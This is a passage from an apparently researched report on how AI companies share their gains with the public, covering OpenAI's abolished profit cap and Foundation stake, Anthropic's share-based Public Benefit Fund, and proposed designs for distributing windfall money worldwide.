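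| Microsoft | $92 billion | $570 billion | $3.5 trillion |
| All holders | $275 billion | $1.7 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

The table assumes that the increase applies to every ceiling and that OpenAI pays nothing out in the meantime. It leaves out the inflation adjustment.

If OpenAI had paid investors nothing, the first increase alone would have added $55 billion to the amount due to them before the nonprofit received any excess. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion, and it was losing money. The brackets of the 2020 windfall function also rise over time, but only as fast as the world economy grows.

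The effect on the nonprofit depends on when the money arrives. The next table assumes that the nonprofit receives 2.2% of payouts up to the combined ceiling and all payouts above that ceiling.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part at the 2023 ceilings | Nonprofit's part after ten years of increases |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
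| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $22 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

So the increases would have done little for investors if OpenAI's success were enormous, but they could have wiped out most of the nonprofit's gain if it were only very large. OpenAI made this concession in 2023 without announcing it, nearly two years before it proposed to abolish the cap.

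### From the plan of December 2024 to ordinary shares

In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 its rivals were spending a combined hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, which Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history, and was already looking for more. Fortune reported that the cap and OpenAI's unusual structure may have put off some investors.

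On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published its plan to replace the partnership with a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a shareholder and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company as well as its claim to the excess profits.

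The plan met opposition, and in May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge after all. The company still planned to drop the cap. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

According to GeekWire, a funding round led by the Japanese investment firm SoftBank required OpenAI to complete the conversion by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware put SoftBank's total investment at $30 billion. Microsoft, which had supplied 85% of the partnership's capital in 2019, could also block any change to OpenAI's structure.

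Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation helped Microsoft, because a claim to $92 billion could then justify a larger share of the company. On 11 September the two companies signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to settle the terms.

The recapitalization, which exchanged the old profit rights for shares, closed on 28 October 2025. Every holder, including the nonprofit with its 26%, now had conventional stock with no limit on its value. Microsoft's 27% was worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's old cap would have been about $110 billion after one 20% increase, so its new shares were already worth more on paper than the most it could then have received.

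### Did OpenAI need to remove it?

OpenAI's financial argument is credible when applied to new investors. Venture capitalists expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses, and a cap limits the returns from those successes. SoftBank's condition is stronger evidence of what investors wanted than OpenAI's own account, but it covered the whole conversion, and the reports don't show how much SoftBank cared about the cap itself.

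It is less clear why OpenAI also had to remove earlier investors' caps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the old caps. It also dismisses the worry that investors might have demanded refunds, since those who bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would hardly want their money back at $500 billion. The best answer to this argument is that Microsoft could veto the new shares unless its own cap was removed too. If so, the cap ended because of a right OpenAI had sold to Microsoft in 2019, which the need for new capital gave Microsoft the chance to use.

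Altman gave a second reason in his May 2025 letter. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition could keep profits down, but then investors would never reach their ceilings and the cap would cost them nothing. The cap would matter only if Altman's forecast was wrong and one company pulled far ahead, which is the case it was meant for.

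Critics saw the cap as the part of the structure that reserved the extreme gains for humanity. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". He also quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which argued that the nonprofit was already entitled to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows and gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Fortune (2025) reported a similar worry that profits meant for charity would go to investors, founders and employees.

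Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion. That is plausible if OpenAI earns trillions, or if it earns a trillion soon. It looks too high if profits are slow to arrive and the cap's 20% annual increases applied to everyone. In that case, a payout of $1 trillion after ten years of increases would have brought the nonprofit about $22 billion, while 26% of the same sum is $260 billion. The critics' case is strongest for the outcomes that OpenAI itself used to talk about. Altman once said that OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this would not be okay for one group of investors to have. The cap would have limited investors to a tiny part of a fortune near that size, whereas ordinary shares entitle them to the same percentage however large it gets.

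In return, the nonprofit gained earlier access to money. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, it would have been paid only after everyone else, from profits that didn't yet exist.

### When a cap is worth using

A modest, fixed cap on returns can collect far more than a windfall clause. If OpenAI had earned as much as NVIDIA, whose after-tax profit is $192.9 billion a year, it would have paid off the original $275 billion in less than a year and a half, and all profit after that would have gone to the nonprofit. Under the 2020 windfall function, NVIDIA would owe only $1.1 billion a year.

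A cap also leaves investors' ordinary incentives unchanged until they reach it, because they keep every dollar they are due up to that point. Beyond the cap they keep nothing, whereas under the windfall function a company never gives up more than half of an extra dollar. Investors close to their cap would have little reason to put up more money or support a risky expansion, so a capped company needs either a nonprofit that can make those decisions or new investors with caps of their own.

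New investors create a different problem, because each one raises the total that the company must pay investors before the nonprofit collects all the profits. If OpenAI had taken SoftBank's $30 billion under a sixfold cap, that total would have risen by $180 billion. Altman wrote in 2025 that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars. Raising $300 billion on the same terms would have added $1.8 trillion. Caps of this kind suit a company that can reach its goal with little outside money, as OpenAI thought it could in 2019. A single cap on all investors' combined returns would keep the total fixed, but existing investors would have to give up part of their allowance whenever the company raised more.

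An investor can also profit in ways that a cap on its shares doesn't cover. In 2019 Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it cloud computing than from its capped investment. In the 2025 deal, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. To limit what a partner earns from an AI company, a cap would have to count at least the profit on such contracts.

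A cap's most important weakness for the public is that it pays the nonprofit almost nothing if the company does well but not spectacularly. OpenAI could have earned $200 billion, put many people out of work and owed the nonprofit about $4 billion. A company could guard against this by giving the nonprofit a larger share of profits from the first dollar and keeping the cap in case profits become extremely high. It would also have to keep the cap from rising faster than the company is likely to grow.

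## Pledging shares instead of profits

A gift of shares can pay out much sooner than a profit cap or a windfall clause, because investors will buy a company's shares long before it earns large profits. OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its capped-profit rights for ordinary shares in October 2025, and Anthropic announced its own version of this approach a year later.

### How shares pass on value before there are profits

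A share is a claim on a fraction of whatever the company eventually pays its owners. Buyers will pay for that claim today if they expect large profits later. Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic within weeks of its third-quarter loss. A charity that owned Anthropic shares at the time could have sold them and spent the money.

The terms of the pledge are also simpler, because nobody has to define profit, choose an estimate of GWP or agree on brackets. Pledging shares also closes most of the loopholes in a windfall clause, since a manager who moves profits to another company takes them from every shareholder. The exception is a company whose controlling owners also own the business that receives the profits.

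A company can give away newly created shares without spending cash, but this reduces the fraction of the company that existing shareholders own. If a company with 95 shares creates five more for a charity, the stake of someone who holds 19 shares falls from 20% to 19%.

Even a small stake in a company gives its owner a claim to more money than the 2020 windfall function would require the company to give, over a very wide range of profits. The owner of 5% of a company has a claim on 5% of its profits, however low they are. Under the windfall function, ignoring tax, a company owes less than 5% of its profits until it earns about 1.27% of GWP, or $1.5 trillion a year at present. To owe as much as the owner of a 26% stake like the OpenAI Foundation's could claim, it would have to earn about 13% of GWP, or $16 trillion a year.

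Shares, however, are hard to spend. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that a listed company's donations might come from selling shares or, later, from cash dividends. A fast-growing company may pay no dividends for many years, in which case the holder would have to sell shares to raise cash. But 5% of Anthropic is about 900 million shares, four-fifths as many as it sold in its entire public listing, and selling them quickly would push the price down.

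Selling shares early also defeats part of the purpose of a pledge to share the gains from AGI, which is to pay out most when one AI company becomes extraordinarily rich. Charities usually spread their money across many investments so that one bad year at one company can't ruin them. But a foundation that sells its stake when the company is worth $500 billion gets none of the growth to $5 trillion. A sensible compromise is to sell enough each year to fund a serious grant programme and keep the rest.

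### Bonds that turn into shares, and shares without votes

O'Keefe and colleagues include two financial instruments of this kind among the variants of their clause: contingent convertible bonds and non-voting stock.

A contingent convertible bond is a loan that turns into shares when a specified event happens. Banks issue them to shrink their debts in a crisis, so the usual trigger is heavy losses. In a windfall version, the company would issue a bond to the distributor that turned into shares if the company's value passed a very high level. As with the original clause, signing would cost the owners little as long as reaching that level looked unlikely. But the public would get very little from a company that did well and stopped just short of the trigger, which is also the cap's main weakness.

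Owners who fear losing control can pledge non-voting stock, which carries the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but no say in running the company. Anthropic already uses such stock, called Class N, for its business partners, including Amazon and Google. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have the same rights as its ordinary Class A shares except over voting and conversion. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

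These shares generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A charity that held them on the same terms could therefore sell to ordinary investors without a discount for the missing vote. Until it sold, it would have little power to object if the directors issued shares cheaply to others or changed the company's direction.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

The OpenAI Foundation's shares have gained value since the recapitalization, when they were worth about $130 billion. They were worth $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If the Foundation still owned 26% then, OpenAI was worth about $539 billion. The Foundation also held rights to further shares, valued at $26.8 billion, for a total of $167 billion. That made it the largest charity in the United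 States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing.

The rights to further shares appear to be the warrant that the Foundation received in the recapitalization. Taylor described it only as additional ownership once the company "reaches a valuation milestone". The share price must rise tenfold over 15 years, or about 16.6% a year, which would take a company from $500 billion to $5 trillion before counting any new shares.

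Taylor's announcement does not give the number of shares or the price, if any, that the Foundation would pay for them. Without those terms, an outsider can't check the $26.8 billion figure or work out how much of OpenAI the Foundation would own afterwards. About a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth is a right that could turn out to be worth nothing. If OpenAI's share price rose only eightfold, the Foundation's existing shares would be worth eight times as much, but it would receive no extra shares.

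The 26% figure also dates from October 2025. The Foundation's percentage falls each time OpenAI issues shares to new investors or employees, unless the Foundation receives more shares too. This dilution loses the Foundation money only when somebody gets shares for less than they are worth. Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion and sells new shares for $55.6 billion. The Foundation's stake drops from 26% to 23.4%, but the company now has the extra cash, and 23.4% of $555.6 billion is still $130 billion. The Foundation does get a smaller part of any later growth, though that growth may depend on the money raised.

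So far, the Foundation has given away very little of this wealth. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. That total is 0.025% of its year-end holdings, although the comparison is harsh because it had owned the shares for only two months.

The Foundation's grants in 2026 are a better test. IT之家 reports that it approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. In 2025 Taylor had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. At the 2026 pace, approving $25 billion would take almost 17 years.

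Pollard and Grantham-Philips note that US rules require foundations to distribute at least 5% of their endowment each year. At that rate, $167 billion would produce about $8.4 billion a year, more than five times the Foundation's current pace. The slower pace is partly excusable, because OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027 and a new organisation can waste a lot of money by spending too fast. But the nonprofit gained earlier access to money by giving up the cap, and this helps nobody until the Foundation spends that money.

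### When the stake is worth more than the cap

Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Let C be the most that all the capped investors together could receive, and let V be the value of the company, meaning everything it will ever pay its owners. Once the investors have reached their ceilings, the nonprofit gets V − C under the cap. With 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

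V − C = 0.26V, so V = C/0.74.

Below that value the nonprofit does better with the shares, and above it the cap would have paid more.

| Capped claims of everyone else (C) | Shares are better until V reaches | Nonprofit under the cap if V is $1 trillion | Nonprofit with 26% if V is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $269 billion: the 2023 ceilings | $364 billion | $731 billion | $260 billion |
| $449 billion: the same, plus SoftBank's $30 billion at six times | $607 billion | $551 billion | $260 billion |
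| $1.67 trillion: the 2023 ceilings after ten yearly increases of 20% | $2.25 trillion | $22 billion | $260 billion |

The second row is hypothetical, because SoftBank wanted ordinary shares. In the last row, investors are still below their ceilings at $1 trillion, so the nonprofit gets only its 2.2%.

The top row is weaker evidence against the recapitalization than it first appears. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, well above $364 billion. If a buyer had paid $500 billion in cash for the whole company on the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received $231 billion, compared with the $130 billion of shares it got. But the 2023 figure for C was out of date by then, because OpenAI had raised more money and the yearly increases had begun. The $500 billion also reflected profits that investors expected many years later, when the ceilings would have been much higher.

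In the most extreme outcomes, no plausible stake would give the nonprofit as much as the cap would have. Above the break-even point, the nonprofit's shares bring it 26 cents of each extra dollar of value, while the cap would have brought it the full dollar. If OpenAI paid its owners $5 trillion over its lifetime, the Foundation would need 95% of the shares to receive as much as it would have under the 2023 ceilings, or 67% to match the ceilings after ten years of increases. The warrant narrows this gap but would have to be enormous to close it.

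### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Under the plan Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would start with a smaller stake, 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approved. The board could then add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above "a set baseline". Anthropic wrote that the Fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The only example it gave of a problem to address was AI's effect on workers. It also promised that nobody would use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

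Three days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money. The company had promised to share more about the Fund's structure and governance in the coming months.

The stock market listing came first, and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic's announcement when the sale closed covers the proceeds and the buyers but gives no result for the stockholder vote on the Fund (Anthropic, 2026). Approval should not be difficult to get, because since the listing the seven co-founders have controlled 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, through a company they own together. They could pass the plan on their own in an ordinary vote held after the listing.

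The listing also diluted existing shareholders. Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion new shares, roughly 8% of the enlarged company, to the public and seven business partners. If the Fund's 5% refers to the number of shares before the listing, it is now about 4.6%. As with OpenAI, the cash Anthropic received for the new shares makes up for the difference. A pledge should still specify the date on which the shares are counted.

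### How quickly the Fund could grow

"Every 50% increase" could mean two things. The steps could compound, with each one coming when the company is worth 50% more than it was at the previous step, or each step could equal half the original baseline. The difference is small at first but becomes enormous as the company's value rises.

| Company value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's part if steps compound | Fund's part if each step is half the baseline |
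|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
| 20 | 19% | 81% |

If each step is 50% above the last, there are five steps between one and ten times the baseline, because the fifth comes at 7.6 times and the sixth at 11.4 times. Those five steps add 10 percentage points to the original 5%. If each step is instead half the baseline, there are 18 steps over the same range, and they add 36 percentage points.

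Anthropic almost certainly means the first reading, because under the second the Fund would be owed more than the whole company once the company's value reached 25 times the baseline. The pledge still needs a written formula, since it could be read as worth either 15% or 41% of the company.

The choice of baseline already affects whether the board can add to the pledge. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and it listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about 55% more. If the baseline is the May figure, Anthropic passed the first step on the day it listed, and the board could already add 2%, worth $30 billion. Anthropic would have to reach $2.25 trillion to pass the first step if the baseline is the listing price.

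The rule also depends on the company's value, which rises when the company raises cash or buys another business with its own shares, even if existing shares have gained nothing. OpenAI's warrant depends on the share price, which better measures how much the owners have gained. But OpenAI's Foundation has to wait for a tenfold rise. Anthropic's Fund could hold 15% under the compounding rule by the time the company had grown ninefold, provided the board had approved every step.

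That proviso is large because the directors could decide against the first 2%, which would be worth $45 billion with a baseline of $1.5 trillion. They might have good reasons to, such as needing the shares to recruit staff. Only the initial 5% is a commitment. The rest is a plan that investors know about in advance, which Ritter considers useful because they can see what they are buying.

The board's make-up gives some reason to expect that it would approve the extra shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and whose job is to keep it to its public purpose. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three of the seven directors and nominates a fourth, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders' votes decide the other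 three seats. Directors chosen by people who own no shares should find it easier to give shares away, but neither the trust nor the founders can count on four votes, because the fourth director needs the support of both.

### Whether the shares have left Anthropic

The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so putting shares into it is very different from giving them to a separate charity.

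Suppose a company has 100 shares and its subsidiary holds five of them. The outsiders who hold the other 95 also own the subsidiary through the company, so together they still own everything. The public receives nothing until the subsidiary gives its five shares to a charity. The outsiders' stake then falls to 95%.

The law and accounting rules reflect this. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, doesn't let a company vote its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, and a group's accounts don't count such shares as outstanding. Similarly, Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only once the shares reach a public charity, Brian Mittendorf and Katherina Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania told Pollard and Grantham-Philips.

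So in economic terms the shares stay inside Anthropic until the Fund gives them away, or sells them and spends the money. Anthropic could also dissolve the Fund and take the shares back, unless the LLC's founding agreement forbids it. Anyone who bought all of Anthropic would also get the Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's shares are better protected because the Foundation is a separate nonprofit that has to use them for its stated purpose, although its board overlaps with the company's.

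Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. This is a reasonable argument. Mittendorf agrees that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a US charity could not. If AI's main harm is lost wages, sending people money may be the best thing the Fund could do, and an ordinary charity would be poorly suited to that. LLCs are also common among rich Silicon Valley donors, including Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

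But the argument supports only the choice of an LLC and doesn't explain why Anthropic kept ownership of it. Independent trustees could own an LLC with the same freedom to pay individuals, and Anthropic then couldn't take the shares back. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic wants to keep its options open while it works out what the Fund is for.

Critics object to that uncertainty. Mittendorf calls the plan a commitment to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals", and says that giving outside the usual charitable forms puts a company in a grey area, because it is less clear how the public benefits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, wrote more bluntly that Anthropic was "playing games" by courting public favour while it kept control and resisted disclosure. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found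 it too abstract to discuss in detail.

Marcus is right about control, but his complaint about disclosure is harder to judge. An LLC has to disclose less than a foundation and has no minimum payout. But Anthropic is now a listed company, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that he expects listing to lead to much more disclosure, partly because investors will keep asking for information. Shareholders clearly have an interest in gifts worth tens of billions of dollars, though less in whether the money did the recipients any good.

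### What the founders and employees have promised

When Anthropic announced the Fund, it said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, including those it had counted in earlier pledges. The earlier pledges therefore cover about 15% of the company, or $225 billion at the listing price, which is three times as much as the Fund.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Employees can also pledge some of their shares to charity, and Anthropic matches these pledges. About half of the staff take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Fortune (2026) that the founders see philanthropy as part of how the company should be run.

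Adding these together as one percentage hides who has promised what. Anthropic can commit the Fund's shares and the shares it uses for matching, but the founders' 80% is a set of personal promises, and the company's 20% figure depends on seven people keeping them. A pledge of wealth is also more open to interpretation than a pledge of shares. A founder can keep the shares for decades and still intend to give the money away, and the amount will depend on the share price at the time.

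The matching scheme has a clear advantage over the Fund and the founders' pledges because it spreads decisions about giving among many employees, so a change of mind at the top of the company has less effect on the total. But all the other shareholders bear the cost of the matching shares.

Founders of other companies often keep their shares because giving them away would reduce their voting power. That reason largely no longer applies at Anthropic, where the founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single special share with no claim on profits. Under the published terms, they could donate most of their ordinary shares and still control the general stockholder vote.

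## Deciding who receives the money

Anthropic has said how many shares its Public Benefit Fund will start with, but not who will benefit from them. The 2020 Windfall Clause proposal similarly left for later the full design of the distributor, which would pass on a signatory's money. O'Keefe and colleagues offered four tests for a distributor and three sketches of one, and expected its design to take up much of the negotiation over any real clause.

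### Four tests for a distributor

A distributor should be effective, which in the broadest sense means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues also define effectiveness more narrowly, as repairing harm caused by AI, such as unemployment. A translator in Madrid who has lost her income to AI has a strong claim under the narrow definition, but a child in Niger at risk of malaria has the stronger claim under the broad one, despite having lost nothing to AI. A clause that promises only to "benefit humanity" leaves the choice between these definitions to whoever runs the distributor.

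The distributor should also be accountable, so that powerful people can't divert the money to their own ends. It could publish its reasons for major decisions, require two people to approve every payment, reward whistleblowers and submit to outside review.

An honest and competent board may still have no right to decide for everyone else, so legitimacy is a separate test. O'Keefe and colleagues think everyone should have some voice in how a distributor spends money meant for everyone. For example, people could elect some of the decision-makers, or international organisations could help set priorities.

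Finally, the arrangement has to be acceptable to companies, since nobody can make them sign. To encourage them, a distributor could publicise a company's generosity or give it some influence over spending.

These tests conflict. A company with influence over grants can favour its home city or its customers, which the accountability rules are supposed to prevent. A distributor can also lose legitimacy by being effective. The most cost-effective projects are mostly in the poorest countries, so a fund that followed the evidence would spend almost nothing in Italy or Japan, and people there might object. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount each year, perhaps in proportion to its population. This would make the fund easier to defend politically, but it would save fewer lives.

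### Three designs

The sketches in the 2020 report differ mainly in how many decisions somebody has to make between the company's payment and the final recipient.

| Distributor | Path of the money | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Company → fund → grants to projects | Expert managers |
| Windfall Trust | Company → trust → every living person | Trustees with a duty to all beneficiaries |
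| AI for Good Fund | Company → oversight body → specialist teams → projects | A board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives |

The managers of the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be experts in fields such as public health and economics. They would come from different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also cap what any one country or grant receives, which would limit how much someone could steal by corrupting one manager. In an emergency, a large majority of the managers could lift the cap.

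Outsiders would also need a way to challenge the managers. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, in which the charity's charter gives an outside group the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

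The Windfall Trust would work like a family trust with all of humanity as its beneficiaries. The trustees could pay the money out in equal shares or invest some of it for later generations. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in different countries, so that if a government seized one, the company could pay the others. They leave open how to administer a trust with eight billion beneficiaries, hundreds of millions of whom have no official proof of identity.

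The trust could also offer to buy the company or some of its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a benefit to investors, who would get some of the pledged money back. But it is also a risk to everyone else, because the trustees could overpay and return the public's money to the shareholders who had pledged it.

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending hunger and extreme poverty. Its specialist teams, or "pods", would each cover a field such as health or infrastructure. They could hire researchers, collect training data and buy computing power. An oversight body would create, merge and close pods depending on their results.

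This design gives AI companies the largest role. They would have seats on the oversight board, and a signatory could supply its own AI systems and deduct their value from what it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow this only when a pod asked for the systems, but the contract would also need a rule for pricing them. A company that deducts $1 billion for access at its list price may have spent a small fraction of that on providing it. Valuing the systems at what they cost the company to provide would remove most of the incentive to exploit this difference.

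### Dividing $488 billion

The choice of recipients can matter more than the size of the payment. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company with a $5 trillion profit owes $488 billion for the year. They ask whether states should get equal shares or shares in proportion to their population, and whether poorer states should get more. With today's populations, these options would divide the money very differently.

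| Rule | Each share | India receives | Tuvalu receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 8.2 billion people | About $60 | About $87 billion | About $600,000 |
| Equal shares for 193 states | About $2.5 billion | About $2.5 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Equal shares for the poorest billion people | $488 | Depends on how many of them live there | Depends on how many of them live there |

Giving every state an equal share would follow the UN General Assembly's one-country-one-vote rule, and governments might accept this option most easily. But Tuvalu, a Pacific nation of about 10,000 people, would receive roughly $250,000 per resident, and India would receive less than $2 per resident. The money would also go to governments, some of which would steal it.

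Paying everyone equally is fairer and easy to explain, but $60 a year would change few lives in rich countries. Paying only the poorest billion would do far more for each recipient. Someone on the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day lives on about $1,100 a year, so $488 would add nearly half to that. In practice the money would go further, because the line is set at American prices and most things are cheaper in poor countries. But the poorest billion are hard to identify, because they often have no formal income to check.

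Equal payments to everyone would be pointless with the sums that companies might owe today. Under the 2020 formula, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Alphabet would together owe about $1.6 billion at their 2026 profits, or 20 cents per person. Paying everyone alive $1,000 a year would cost $8.2 trillion annually. A single company would owe that much under the clause only if its profits reached about 20% of gross world product (GWP), or $24 trillion a year. Paying the same amount to only the poorest billion people would cost $1 trillion, which a company would owe once its profits reached about 5% of GWP.

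A distributor needs a plan for small sums as well as enormous ones. It could start with the poorest people and add others as payments grew, provided the contract fixed the order in advance. Otherwise, people in richer countries would have a strong reason to demand a different order once the sums became large.

### Cash or public goods

O'Keefe and colleagues support giving people cash but don't want a distributor to give only cash. They cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had found that giving cash works well against poverty but that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention and deworming, did more good per dollar.

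Cash payments also do little to fund public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. Few people would spend their $60 on vaccine research, because one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference and everyone gets the vaccine anyway. If the $488 billion were pooled, it could fund a great deal of research. Universal payments are also a poor way to compensate the people AI harms, since someone whose job is safe gets as much as someone who has lost theirs.

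Paying everyone the same amount leaves the distributor with few decisions that anyone could corrupt or lobby over. Recipients also know more about their own needs than a committee does. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a compromise called "Liberal Radicalism", in which a central fund tops up people's own small contributions to public projects and gives the most to projects with many supporters. The public would choose the projects, but the fund would need to stop people from creating fake supporters.

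The best mix of cash payments and programmes depends on what AI has done to wages. While most people can still earn a living, research and health programmes for the poor look like the better use of a limited sum. If AI has made most work worthless, people will need an income, which these programmes don't provide.

Giving people shares directly would be riskier than giving them cash. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for the nonprofit Windfall Trust, Yelizarova recalls that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the fall of the Soviet Union. Many people needed money and knew little about markets, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became oligarchs. She thinks Czechoslovakia did better because its government explained the scheme and its economy was more stable. Her contrast is slightly overstated, since managers of Czech investment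 funds later became notorious for stripping companies of their assets. A common fund that pays people from its returns but doesn't let them sell their shares would prevent such cheap sales, though it would still need protection from its own managers.

### Where company money goes now

The OpenAI Foundation is closest in form to the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, because it makes grants to projects rather than paying individuals. Its home page lists three programmes. Two are for the causes it chose in 2025, curing diseases and AI resilience. The third, for civil society and philanthropy, helps communities "worldwide" benefit from AI.

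The home page groups this work by purpose and gives no totals by country. Some of it is clearly relevant to poorer countries. In September 2026, the Foundation announced work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, most of whom live in Asia and Africa, and on making AI useful to more people through voice. But readers can't tell from the programmes alone whether people outside the United States get half of the benefit or a twentieth.

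Even a full list of grants by country could mislead. A grant to a laboratory in Boston might produce a treatment for a disease that mostly kills people in Nigeria, or a treatment that only Americans can afford. A useful account would show where each grantee is based, where the intended beneficiaries live, and whether the grant requires affordable access to the results. Information about access matters most for medical research, which is supposed to receive much of the Foundation's money.

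Anthropic has said less about recipients, and its announcement of the Fund named none. In May 2026, Daniela Amodei told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to lead to more giving for disease research and to help everyone around the world share in AI's prosperity. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects, Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy advised the company to support existing, effective nonprofits, and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who assumed that business skill would make them wise donors.

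Both companies' schemes clearly meet only one of the 2020 tests, acceptance by companies, since the companies designed the schemes themselves. The Foundation's grants may prove effective, but neither scheme gives its intended beneficiaries a vote on who gets the money, and nothing guarantees a share for people outside the United States.

### The organisation called the Windfall Trust

The Future of Life Institute, which published the Asilomar principles, tried to set up a trust for everyone. It worked on a legal structure, investment principles, a formula for payouts, and plans for governance and funding. The trust would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and build up to a minimum income for everyone. In late 2024, the institute was moving this work into a separate organisation.

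That organisation took its name from the 2020 sketch, but it is a research and policy group. The Windfall Trust now describes itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to guiding society through the AI economic transition", and it publishes articles and a newsletter. Its main tool for governments is the Windfall Policy Atlas, a collection of policy ideas. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says that few policymakers are developing responses to AI's economic effects, and offers the collection as a starting point. This change of emphasis is sensible while there is no windfall to distribute, but a distributor still has to be built.

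Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the organisation, still argues for a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from a fund that holds AI wealth for everyone. She proposes starting in the poorest communities, which would help people early and build the systems needed for wider payments later.

Her two precedents show how a dividend's legal form affects its security. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil wealth, but residents don't own the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they are adults.

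Both schemes also serve small groups with a government of their own. Alaska has fewer than 750,000 residents. The state can identify them, and they can vote out politicians who cut the dividend. A global fund would have neither advantage. Yelizarova acknowledges that giving every person a legal claim would require new legal thinking and cooperation between governments.

### The turn to American recipients in 2026

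While the Windfall Trust worked on global payments, the American debate moved towards paying Americans. OpenAI published policy proposals on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The proposals included a public wealth fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* gives the economic case for the fund, which is that more people need to be owners as income shifts from workers to the owners of machines.

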